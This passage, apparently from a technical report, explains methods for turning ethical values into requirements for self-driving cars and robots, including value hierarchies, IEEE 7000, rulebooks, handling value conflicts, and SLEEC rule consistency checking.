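3. Which values do the team members think are so important that they want to preserve them in society?

Asking the question about character could bring up whether children who grow up with cars that always stop will learn to step out at the crossing without looking, which a list of collisions would miss.

The team then groups the answers into core values, such as privacy or safety, and "value qualities", the specific forms a core value takes. For example, a pedestrian's wish to know that the car has noticed them could be a value quality of safety. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team fills gaps in each group using the law and the philosophical literature. Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups using seven criteria. Two of these are that the organisation does not use people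 merely as a means and that its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking.

Next, the team turns each pair of core value and value quality into an "ethical value requirement" and enters it in a Value Register. For the crossing, the entry might read, "A waiting pedestrian shall be able to tell that the car is giving way while it is still 15 metres away." From this, engineers could derive a system requirement that the car begin braking at 25 metres. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would slow it from 25 mph to about 18 mph by the 15-metre point. The engineers would then have to test whether pedestrians notice the difference.

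Some entries concern the organisation instead of the product. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example of a shop app that lets customers call for help, the retailer also has to hire enough staff to answer the calls. A robotaxi company might need people to investigate complaints from pedestrians. Engineers could easily leave out this requirement if they thought only about the planner.

The lists of values and requirements get long. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform might violate values and 63 values it might promote. If each of these led to only two requirements, the company would have 234 requirements to write, test and keep current, though grouping and ranking should reduce the number.

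Spiekermann and Winkler advise Value Leads not to begin with a ready-made list of principles, because it can bias what people look for. Their evidence is an exercise on software that tracks customers' locations in a fashion shop. Students who had read such a list named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Students who had instead visited the shop learned that its older customers mainly wanted help and cared less about privacy if they got that help in return. Because only the second group had met customers, the exercise can't show that the list caused the difference. If the list did cause it, the ontology-based method has the same weakness.

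Published uses of IEEE 7000 on road vehicles are hard to find. A carmaker would also have to supplement the standard once the cars were on the road. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) rates the IEEE 7000 series as covering deployment and monitoring only in part. The ranking also has limited use at the crossing, because managers who put pedestrians' safety first would still not know whether to choose the slow pass or the full stop.

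### Values as goals in a model

Many requirements engineers already draw goal models, which are diagrams that break down what a system should achieve into smaller goals and finally into tasks. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) adds "normative goals", which represent values, alongside the functional goals, which describe what the system is for. A third type, adaptation goals, covers how the system should adjust when circumstances change.

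Engineers fill in a form for each normative goal. The form includes the law or guideline the goal comes from, the principle it serves, the condition that must hold and the event that triggers it. Software then translates the goals and tasks into SLEEC rules (structured rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements) and checks them for contradictions.

The example is medical, a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. One normative goal serves autonomy by restricting monitoring to the signs that the patient has authorised. The formal version is

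$$\forall s\in \text{Sensors}:\ (\text{ConsentStatus}=\text{Full}\ \wedge\ s\notin\text{AuthorizedSensors})\Rightarrow \neg\,\text{Monitor}(s)$$

In words, if the patient has given full consent, the system must not monitor through any sensor $s$ that the patient hasn't authorised. The plain-language version has no condition about full consent. Taken alone, the formula sets no limit when consent is only partial, which is when the patient most needs one. Other parts of the model deal with partial consent, so the system may still behave properly, but the last step, writing the formula, can evidently lose part of a value even when specialists do it.

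The software detected a conflict that a person could easily miss. If a patient moves to partial consent while the system is monitoring them outdoors, the new consent forbids the monitoring, but a functional rule requires it to continue. To resolve this, Silva Junior and colleagues brought together two requirements experts and the engineer responsible for the system. The engineer objected that switching the sensors off would defeat the system's main purpose. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement that had restricted outdoor tracking.

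A similar tool should be able to detect the car stuck at the kerb. The engineers would enter "let waiting pedestrians cross" as a normative goal and "reach the destination" as a functional one. They would also have to give the functional goal a time limit, because however long the car waits, it hasn't broken a rule that only requires it to arrive eventually.

### Comparing the methods

Nobody seems to have timed these methods side by side on the same problem, so the effort entries in this table are rough estimates.

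| Method | Traceability | Effort | Evidence of use | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values hierarchy | Designers link each requirement to a norm and a value by hand | Low for one scene | Mostly researchers' examples, such as hen housing | What the value means and whether the norms are sufficient |
| Ontology-based method | Each requirement belongs to a principle and its concepts | Moderate, since analysts must learn the concepts | A driverless car on paper | Exact wording, thresholds and (so far) justice |
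| IEEE 7000 | A register connects values to technical and organisational requirements | High, with many people involved | Case studies outside road transport, some by students | Ranking and thresholds |
| Normative goal models | Software connects goals, tasks and rules | High, with formal modelling | One medical system and three participants | Which goals to include and how to resolve conflicts |

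None of this evidence shows that any of these methods leads to better driving. A company could reasonably begin with a values hierarchy for a few important scenes, because it takes little effort and quickly shows where people disagree. A register makes requirements traceable, which becomes more valuable as their number grows. For example, if a city lowers the speed limit near schools, engineers need to find every requirement that assumed the old one. Formal modelling is probably worth the trouble only where requirements interact in ways that people can't easily check by reading.

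Reuse could reduce the work. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) proposes hierarchies that organisations can reuse, and argues that these would give teams without their own experts access to expert knowledge. For cars, the norms should be easier to reuse than the requirements. People in most cities want to cross the street without alarm, but a requirement based on measurements from a wide, dry street may be wrong for a narrow, icy one.

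### Whether decomposition hides the moral choices

Once the value of protecting pedestrians becomes "within 1 metre of the kerb", it looks like a setting for a perception engineer to adjust. Someone who would never agree to give cautious pedestrians less protection might approve the figure without questioning it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven quote a related warning from Selbst and colleagues about the "formalism trap", in which designers expect a mathematical definition to settle what a contested idea such as fairness means. One participant in the discussion of van de Poel's hen example observed that what is easy to measure isn't necessarily what is valuable.

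Van de Poel replies that a hierarchy makes these choices explicit, so that people can argue about them. It can also show what kind of disagreement they have. If a passenger and a pedestrian disagree about whether fright counts as harm, they have different conceptions of protection, and measuring distances won't help. If they agree on the norm and dispute only the 1 metre distance, watching where people wait might settle it.

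The reply is mostly right, because without a hierarchy the same choices would be made in the weights of the cost function, where outsiders are even less likely to find them. But a finished hierarchy shows only what the designers kept. A reader who saw the full-stop requirement listed under its norm would not learn that the team had considered letting the car pass slowly, or that a car can meet the requirement and still approach in a frightening way. At each step, designers should record the alternative they rejected and what they know the chosen requirement fails to capture, and let the people affected read the record.

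Some choices come before building the hierarchy. At the same lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cares about hens should refuse to design a battery cage. Van de Poel agreed that the question mattered morally but said his approach didn't cover it. Similarly, a company could write excellent requirements for driving past a school gate at closing time without asking whether its cars should take another street.

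The body-sensor case supports both the objection and the reply. Three specialists removed a restriction on tracking people who had limited their consent, and no patient took part in the decision. An engineer reading only the final rules would see a consistent system. But because Silva Junior and colleagues published the conflict and its resolution, a patient can see what was given up and object.

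## Settling conflicts between values

A car that stops for everyone waiting at a crossing protects pedestrians but delays its passengers. Even after writing a requirement for each value, designers still have to decide which value takes priority. A value conflict exists when designers must choose between at least two options, the best option for one value is not the best for another, and neither value trumps the other. One value trumps another if even a tiny gain in it is worth more than any loss in the other.

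Van de Poel distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between people. People may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means or what it requires in a particular design. An engineer deciding alone how a car should behave at a pedestrian crossing would still face the conflict between safety and mobility. The disagreement between pedestrians and passengers is an additional problem and may need a different remedy.

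Van de Poel lists four kinds of strategy for handling conflicts between values. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best overall design, as cost-benefit analysis and multi-criteria weighting do. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum, which is called satisficing. They can respecify a value by finding other requirements that still do it justice. Or they can invent a design that avoids the conflict.

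### Three methods and three answers

Suppose a company is comparing three designs for a car that approaches a waiting pedestrian. The first keeps its speed and brakes only if the person steps out, the second passes at 10 mph, and the third stops. The figures are invented, and the scores run from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Design | Injuries per 100 million approaches | Average delay | Pedestrian safety | Pedestrian reassurance | Passenger mobility |
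|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | 0 seconds | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Slow pass | 3 | 2 seconds | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Full stop | 1 | 10 seconds | 9 | 9 | 2 |

Cost-benefit analysis compares options by converting their effects into money. If an injury costs $100,000 and a second of delay costs half a cent, 100 million approaches cost $1 million when the car keeps its speed, $1.3 million with the slow pass and $5.1 million with the full stop. On these figures the car should keep its speed, but they leave out fright. If keeping speed frightens one pedestrian in ten and the slow pass frightens nobody, any price above 3 cents per fright makes the slow pass cheaper. To set that price, economists could ask people what they would pay to avoid a fright or what payment they would accept to put up with one. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the choice of question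 could change which design is cheapest.

Multi-criteria weighting multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 50% for safety and 25% each for reassurance and mobility, the full stop scores highest at 7.25, followed by the slow pass at 6.75 and keeping speed at 5. With weights of 40% for safety, 20% for reassurance and 40% for mobility, the slow pass scores highest instead.

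A rule called maximin picks the design whose lowest score is highest. Here that is the slow pass, whose lowest score is 6, compared with 2 for each of the other two designs. Maximin guards against doing very badly on any value, but it ignores every score except the lowest, so a design that scored 5.9, 10 and 10 would lose to the slow pass.

The company could therefore justify any of the three designs by choosing its method after seeing the scores. It should choose the method first and check whether small changes in the prices or weights would alter the result.

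Minimum thresholds may leave several designs or none. Requiring at least 5 for safety and reassurance rules out keeping speed. Adding a minimum of 3 for mobility leaves only the slow pass, and raising the safety minimum to 8 rules that out too. Thresholds are most convincing when they come from outside the decision, such as from a law or a clear moral obligation. A company could use such thresholds to exclude unacceptable designs, look for better ones, and only then make trade-offs between values among the remaining designs.

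### Arrow's theorem

Engineers who distrust numerical scores might prefer to rank the designs on each value and combine the rankings. Kenneth Arrow's theorem limits what they can achieve. Arrow proved it for voters, but the philosopher Maarten Franssen has argued that it applies equally to engineering criteria, with each value taking the place of a voter. With at least two values and three designs, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

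- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.
- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one design is better than another on every value, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two designs does not depend on whether a third is available.
- No single value determines the overall ranking whatever the others favour.

Majority voting shows how a method can fail. Suppose the company ranks the designs on three values:

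| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian safety | Full stop | Slow pass | Keep speed |
| Safety of the traffic behind | Slow pass | Keep speed | Full stop |
| Clarity about what the car will do | Keep speed | Full stop | Slow pass |

The full stop beats the slow pass on two values out of three, the slow pass beats keeping speed on two, and keeping speed beats the full stop on two, so the method produces a cycle with no winner. A Borda count avoids cycles but violates the condition about a third design, which is why adding a stop one metre further back changed the result in the earlier example.

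The theorem rules out a method that works for every combination of rankings, but a particular case may still have an obvious answer. Engineers can also avoid this limit by using more information than rankings contain. Weighted scores do this if a point of safety is worth a fixed number of points of mobility. Maximin requires only a judgement about which score is better, such as that a 6 for reassurance is better than a 2 for mobility. Thresholds avoid the problem by sorting designs into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking them.

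Each way out of the conflict requires extra information that somebody must be able to defend. Some people reject certain trade-offs altogether. Someone who would betray a friend for a large enough sum has arguably misunderstood friendship, and a bereaved family may likewise feel that anyone who uses a formula to weigh a death against minutes saved has misunderstood the value of a life.

### Respecification and innovation

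Makers of household refrigerators had to replace a coolant in the 1990s because it damaged the ozone layer. Among the chemicals they considered, those with more hydrogen atoms stayed in the atmosphere for less time but were more flammable. Industry at first preferred HFC-134a, which isn't flammable but is a strong greenhouse gas. Greenpeace then persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant. The refrigerator passed safety approval, and other European manufacturers followed. Safety had meant using a coolant that doesn't burn, but it now meant a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator.

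A car company could similarly respecify reassurance. Requiring the car to stop conflicts directly with mobility. If the company instead requires that pedestrians can tell in good time that the car will let them cross, the car might meet the requirement by slowing early, without stopping. The new requirement may protect people less, so the company should test it with pedestrians, including those who can't see the car slow down.

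Innovation changes which designs are possible. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off an estuary called the Eastern Scheldt. Environmentalists and fishermen objected, and in 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close when a flood threatened. The design kept much of the safety without cutting the estuary off from the tides.

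At the crossing, better sensors might achieve something similar. A car travelling at 25 mph that detects the pedestrian from 60 metres away can slow gently to 15 mph and arrive after about seven and a half seconds instead of five and a half. A person who sets off at once and needs six seconds to cross would be clear of the road by then. But someone who hesitates would still be in the road, so the company would also need a rule for that case.

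### Rulebooks

Another approach is to decide in advance which rule takes priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how they did this for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds the car spends above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies. Because the rules are measures and not constraints, the planner can still choose the least harmful option when a collision is unavoidable.

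A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. The order can be partial, which means that some pairs of rules may have no ranking relative to each other. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is a rule } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

where $r(x)$ is how badly $x$ breaks rule $r$, and $r'>r$ means that $r'$ has higher priority. In other words, a manoeuvre can be worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one. When all the rules stand in a single line, the planner simply compares two manoeuvres on the highest-ranked rule on which they differ.

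In an example from Censi and colleagues, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane. The highest-priority rule is to avoid getting stuck, and the lowest is to keep the path short. The rules to leave enough room and to stay in lane fall between these, and neither ranks above the other.

| Path | Gets stuck | Too little room | Leaves the lane | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
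| Squeeze past | No | Yes | No | Short |
| Pull out | No | No | Yes | Longer |
| Pull out further | No | No | Yes | Longest |

Squeezing past beats staying behind because it does better on the top rule, so its extra length doesn't matter. Pulling out beats pulling out further because it is shorter and the two are otherwise equal. Squeezing past and pulling out can't be compared, since squeezing past breaks the rule on room and pulling out breaks the rule on lane-keeping. If engineers then rank room above lane-keeping, the car pulls out, and if they choose the opposite order, it squeezes past. The researchers got both results in planning tests for a Renault Zoe.

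The gaps are deliberate, so that a regulator could publish a short rulebook and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues prove that manufacturers can add priorities between existing rules, or add new rules with the lowest priority, without reversing any preference in the original rulebook.

Another of their tests shows how much the order can matter. It fed the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, so that the car could not avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and the expected speed of impact was lower. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. That order protects the company from liability but makes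 the crash faster. It may also be fairer to the driver in the opposite lane, who had done nothing wrong, but a reader of the rulebook would need to know which of these reasons led the company to choose it.

nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

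### The objection to strict priority

A fourth design for the crossing might wait an extra minute after the pedestrian has gone, cutting injuries from 1 to 0.99 per 100 million approaches. If safety has strict priority over mobility, the company must choose this design, and would have to even if the wait were an hour. Strict priority settles the conflict by never letting mobility outweigh a safety gain. Few people follow this rule themselves, since they accept some risk of injury whenever they drive somewhere.

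Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, answers the objection by giving each rule a threshold. For a manoeuvre $\tau$, the planner compares only the excess risk

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau)=\max\{\rho_r(\tau)-\gamma_r,\,0\}$$

where $\rho_r(\tau)$ is the risk of breaking rule $r$ and $\gamma_r$ is the highest acceptable risk. All manoeuvres below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so lower-ranked rules decide between them. If the company accepts up to 3 injuries per 100 million approaches, the slow pass and the full stop are equally safe for this purpose, and the slow pass wins on mobility.

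The decision then depends heavily on the threshold. At a limit of 2, the slow pass fails and every car must stop. The decision also depends on the risk measure, as Wongpiromsarn shows with a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. The car can keep its speed, slow gently, brake hard to a stop or move 1 metre out of its lane. The chance that someone steps out rises from 0.1% if the car keeps its speed to 1% if it slows gently, because some pedestrians think it is giving way, though any collision is less severe. Each of the four manoeuvres is best under some combination of risk measure and thresholds.

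A crash in Romania inspired the example. A Tesla swerved to avoid a person who had fallen into the road, and it hit an oncoming car. The example nevertheless has no rule about hitting other vehicles, so moving out of the lane looks safer than it may be.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a method that searches for the best driving policy under such thresholds and calculates how far its answer could be from the best. The tests so far include a simulated motorway merge, which is much simpler than driving on a city street.

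### Breaking traffic rules on purpose

A rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above staying in lane allows the car to break the law. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) ask when that is justified. They use two cases from a consultation by the UK law reform bodies, exceeding the speed limit and driving onto the pavement. The consultation drew 178 respondents, including manufacturers, police forces and charities.

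Some respondents would never let a car speed. They argued that any tolerance would become the real limit, that tolerances exist only because human drivers and old speedometers are imprecise, and that a car should not begin a manoeuvre that requires speeding. Others would allow speeding for 5 or 10 seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives. Nobody wanted cars to go much faster than the limit, and respondents did not accept a passenger's request as a sufficient reason to speed.

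Most respondents would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would also allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Opponents worried about pedestrians who couldn't get out of the way in time, such as children or blind people. The law has an exception for saving life, but a car would have to recognise when it applied.

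There is a good case for requiring self-driving cars to follow the law strictly. Other people rely on cars to follow the rules, and a pedestrian on the pavement shouldn't have to wonder whether a car has calculated that it may drive there. If a company's cars may break the law whenever its software predicts a benefit, the company also has an incentive to make favourable predictions. Strict rules are easier to test, and lawmakers can add exceptions where the rules cause harm, as they already do for ambulances.

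Reed and colleagues reply that nobody can list every exception in advance. Human drivers use discretion in the remaining cases, which the law expects when it refers to "due care", and the police ignore many small breaches. A self-driving car records every breach, so the authorities would have to decide whether to prosecute them all. The researchers also say that a car cannot learn from driving examples alone why an exception is justified.

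One proposal is for legislators to write "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of which behaviour society considers good or bad. A car would use the function to choose the action with the highest value, including whether to speed or mount the pavement. The function could take account of who acts and how, as well as the outcome. Each country could have its own function, and cars would switch at the border. Manufacturers could still make their cars drive more comfortably or more sportily, for example, as long as the cars followed the function.

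This would make public some of the choices that companies now make in their cost functions. But Reed and colleagues don't supply a goal function, so it is hard to judge whether legislators could write one. They would need to agree on how much risk to a pedestrian is worth taking to let an ambulance through, and the 2023 bus study that followed up the proposal produced broad principles rather than numbers. Until someone writes and tests a goal function, a short list of legal exceptions for preventing serious harm seems safer than a general permission to optimise.

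### Priorities that depend on context

A single order of priority may not suit every trip. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose value-aligned operational design domains. Before the car is on the road, designers specify not only the usual driving conditions but also which goals the car may sacrifice for which others, and when it must hand the decision to someone else.

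Each domain has conditions for entering, remaining and leaving. In Rakow and colleagues' motorway example, the car may enter the domain only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. While there, it may decide how to trade off emissions, travel time and traffic flow. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer, and if the car calculates with 85% confidence that the journey will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do.

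AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which arriving on time matters more than saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, but may not on a leisure trip. For the crossing, a company could rank pedestrians' reassurance above passengers' mobility outside a school and use a different order on a quiet industrial road.

Designers find conflicts by starting with rough assumptions about people's values, simulating typical encounters and showing the problematic ones to the people concerned. They may then be able to remove the conflict. For example, if cyclists dislike close passes, designers can help the car detect cyclists' discomfort, forbid close passes or relax the goal of keeping the journey short.

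Handing over a decision works better on a motorway than at a crossing, which the car reaches in under three seconds. Rakow and colleagues propose that the car prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer comes in time. At the crossing, the car would nearly always end up using the fallback, so designers need to choose it as carefully as any other behaviour.

The proposal consists of a concept and a software outline, and has not been tested on the road. It leaves open how often a car may disregard a value and still count as respecting it. Rakow and colleagues suggest targets such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A similar target would protect pedestrians poorly, because a car could meet it by putting them first on empty streets but not outside schools.

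### Who is entitled to decide

Makers know most about what their cars can do, but they also profit from shorter journeys and lower liability. According to Reed and colleagues, developers would rather have clear guidance than make these decisions. Censi and colleagues, who were developers, wrote that it "should not be up to engineers" to choose priorities concerning safety and liability.

In 2017, the legal scholar Giuseppe Contissa and his colleagues proposed an "ethical knob", a control that would let a passenger choose whether the car favours its passengers, favours other people or treats everyone equally. Reed and colleagues oppose it because a selfish setting could kill a pedestrian whom another setting would have spared. The carmaker would still have to decide what each setting did. Passengers have a better claim to choose between saving fuel and arriving early, if the choice doesn't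 put anyone else at risk.

Legislators have the strongest claim to set the limits on risk to other people, because voters can remove them and their rules apply to every manufacturer. Reed and colleagues suggest an international framework in which national governments set the values. Governments may avoid the task, though, as the US regulator did when it dropped ethics from its guidance in 2017.

Public consultation can inform legislators, but a negotiated compromise may reflect which participants had the most power. Van de Poel warns that such a compromise can be acceptable to powerful stakeholders and still be morally unacceptable. As an alternative, he describes the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Parents might support a 10 mph limit past a school because slower cars frighten children less, and insurers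 might support it because it reduces claims, even if the two groups disagree about how much fright matters.

A reasonable division would let legislators set the top priorities and the limits on risk after public debate, carmakers decide and publish the rest, and passengers make only the choices that affect no one else. People would still argue about the boundaries. A passenger's choice of "urgent" may seem private, yet it would leave the person at the kerb worse off if the car then passed slowly where it would otherwise have stopped.

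## Writing rules with exceptions and checking them for contradictions

Once a company has settled its priorities, engineers have to write rules the car can follow, and most of these need exceptions. A car should stay on its own side of a double line, but perhaps not when it is stuck behind a cyclist riding slowly uphill. It should pull over for an ambulance, but not if that would mean hitting a cyclist. As exceptions build up, two sensible rules can become impossible to obey together, and people reading a long list may not notice.

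SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, are meant to catch such problems before anyone builds the system. Lawyers and ethicists can read them, and software can check them. In 2022, Beverley Townsend of York Law School and her colleagues described how to write them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the whole process in five stages. A team specifies what the system can do, writes the rules, checks them for faults, builds them into the system, and verifies that the system complies. If a stage fails and going back to an earlier one doesn't help, the team cancels the project, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

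### From capabilities to a first rule

The team first lists the system's capabilities, because a rule can refer only to things the system can detect or do. Some capabilities are events, which happen at a particular moment, such as a siren starting or the car pulling over. Others are measures, which are values the system can look up when needed, such as a cyclist's speed. Listing capabilities also raises ethical questions early. For example, a camera that can recognise a fallen person can also intrude on that person's privacy, and a robot that has no way to call for help can't fulfil a duty of care.

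Next, the team chooses the principles that matter and finds a proxy for each, something concrete the system can act on. For a care robot, getting the user's assent can be a proxy for respecting autonomy. For a car behind a cyclist, staying on its own side of a double line could be a proxy for legality. This suggests a first rule that the car must not cross the line for 60 seconds after coming up behind a cyclist. The language requires a time limit for every ban, because without one, a single encounter with a cyclist would bar the car from ever crossing a double line again.

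### Finding the exceptions

The team then asks people with different expertise when the rule would be wrong. Their answers become defeaters, which are stated circumstances in which a rule does not apply or a different response replaces the original one. A lawyer might raise the British exception for passing cyclists who are travelling below 10 mph. A cyclist might reply that this exception would be dangerous if the car couldn't see far enough ahead. With both defeaters, the rule becomes:

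*When* the car comes up behind a cyclist, *then* it must not cross the line *within* 60 seconds, *unless* the cyclist is travelling below 10 mph, *unless* the view ahead is blocked, *then* it must not cross the line *within* 60 seconds.

The first defeater has no response of its own, so it lifts the ban, and the second brings the ban back. In the language that Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, the last defeater that is true decides the response. A car behind a slow cyclist on a blind bend therefore stays behind. If the team had listed the defeaters in the opposite order, the car could have overtaken there.

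*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a similar rule for a healthcare robot. The robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. A further defeater makes the robot open the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

Some tools interpret a chain of defeaters differently. In the system that De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) present in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, a defeater counts only if all the earlier ones are also true. One of their rules for a rehabilitation robot is that when a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule has three defeaters. In order, they have the robot encourage the patient if they did too few repetitions, ask for the patient's views if it has already given encouragement, and alert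 a nurse if the exercises have caused physical problems. A patient who is in pain but has finished every repetition therefore gets the next exercise, whereas the robot would alert the nurse if the last true defeater decided. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and say that severe physical problems should be handled elsewhere in the robot's programming. A team that moves rules from one tool to another should still check for this difference.

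### What a rule means in time

Suppose the trigger happens at time $\tau$ and the time limit is $t$. A rule that requires an event $e$ is met if

$$e \text{ happens at some time } s \text{ with } \tau\le s\le\tau+t$$

and a rule that bans $e$ is met if

$$e \text{ happens at no time } s \text{ with } \tau\le s\le\tau+t$$

The system checks the measures in the defeaters when the trigger happens, and doesn't check them again unless the trigger recurs. A rule can include a fallback, introduced by "otherwise", for when the system misses the deadline. For example, a firefighting drone that films near a bystander must sound an alarm within 2 seconds; otherwise, it must fly home.

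### A contradiction and a redundant rule

The four rules below are invented examples. "Pull over" means moving to the kerb and stopping.

- R1 is the cyclist rule above, with its two defeaters.
- R2: when the car has passed a cyclist, then it must not pull over within 8 seconds.
- R3: when a siren starts behind the car, then it must pull over within 5 seconds.
- R4: when a siren starts behind the car and the road has one lane in each direction, then it must pull over within 10 seconds.

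R2 protects the cyclist from a car that overtakes and then stops directly in front, but its time limit can conflict with R3's. Suppose the car passes the cyclist at second 0 and a siren starts at second 2. R3 requires the car to pull over by second 7, but R2 bans pulling over until second 8, so the car must break one of them. If the siren starts at second 4, the car has until second 9 and can obey both. A few test drives could easily miss a contradiction that depends on a siren starting within 3 seconds of overtaking.

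Software tools can search systematically for contradictions between rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that translates the rules into logic and searches for a situation in which they forbid a required action for all the time left to do it. Getir Yaman and colleagues' tool runs two rules side by side, second by second, and looks for a point at which the system is stuck because it can't obey both. In one of their drone examples, a low battery requires the drone to fly home within a minute. If an alarm sounds 13 seconds later, another rule forbids flying home for 5 minutes, so the drone is stuck when the minute runs out.

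To test whether R4 is redundant, the checker removes it and searches for a drive that obeys the other rules but would break R4. In such a drive, the car would fail to pull over within 10 seconds of a siren starting. But it would already have broken R3 after 5 seconds, so no such drive exists and R4 is redundant.

Redundant rules can cause trouble when someone changes the others. For example, the team might resolve the contradiction by adding a defeater to R3 that gives the car 15 seconds if a cyclist is close behind. R4 would then no longer be redundant, because on most ordinary roads it would reimpose the 10-second limit that the team had just relaxed.

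The repair also fails if the siren starts 2 seconds before the car gets past the cyclist. No cyclist is behind the car yet, so the car still has only 5 seconds to pull over. During the first 2 seconds, the car is alongside the cyclist and would hit them if it pulled over, and R2 rules out pulling over during the last 3. The team therefore needs to run the check again after every repair.

### Gaps, excessive strictness and faulty designs

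A set of rules without contradictions can still allow bad behaviour. To find such gaps, people write down a specific concern, and the checker looks for a sequence of events that obeys every rule but where it still happens. One concern might be that the car crosses the line when it can't see ahead. Suppose the view is clear when the car comes up behind a slow cyclist, so R1 lifts the ban. Twenty seconds later a bend blocks the view, and the car crosses the line anyway. This obeys R1, because R1 depends on the view only when the car first comes up behind the cyclist. The team could close this gap by adding a rule that applies whenever the car is about to cross a line.

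Rules can also be too strict for the system to do its job. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call emergency support within 4 minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call. But an unconscious person can't assent, so this rule would prevent the robot from calling for help. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent, so the robot also needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" The original ban also conflicted with a rule about smoke alarms, so the revision shortened the ban to one minute.

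Once the rules are consistent, a tool can compare them with a model of the system's design. In another example with the same robot, the engineers' design let it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching cooking ingredients when the user fell, and took more than 4 minutes to call for help. This check covers only the model, so engineers still have to test whether the finished system behaves the same way.

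### Published case studies

Most of the published case studies concern care robots, drones and similar systems. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), a tutorial on the method, uses a robot that helps people dress as its example. But two of Feng and colleagues' nine case studies involve driving. AutoCar gives priority to emergency vehicles, and SafeSCAD keeps a human driver attentive while the driver and the car share control.

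| System | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Too strict | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCar (Feng and colleagues) | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| SafeSCAD (Feng and colleagues) | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Firefighting drone (Getir Yaman and colleagues) | 17 | 8 | 22 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Dressing robot (Getir Yaman and colleagues) | 21 | 3 | 6 | Not checked | Not checked |

Eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist and three engineers, wrote a total of 233 rules for Feng and colleagues' nine case studies. They reviewed the rules by hand before running the tool, which still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of excessive strictness and 38 gaps. The conflicts were easy to miss because each involved only two or three rules and arose only in narrow circumstances. The tool took less than a minute per case study on a laptop.

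This is good evidence that the checker finds faults that careful readers miss. It is weaker evidence that people can use the tool without help, because the rule-writers were co-authors of the study, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the tool's developers. The study also had no control group. A later version, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), includes a rule editor and readable explanations of faults, but its preliminary study had only eight participants.

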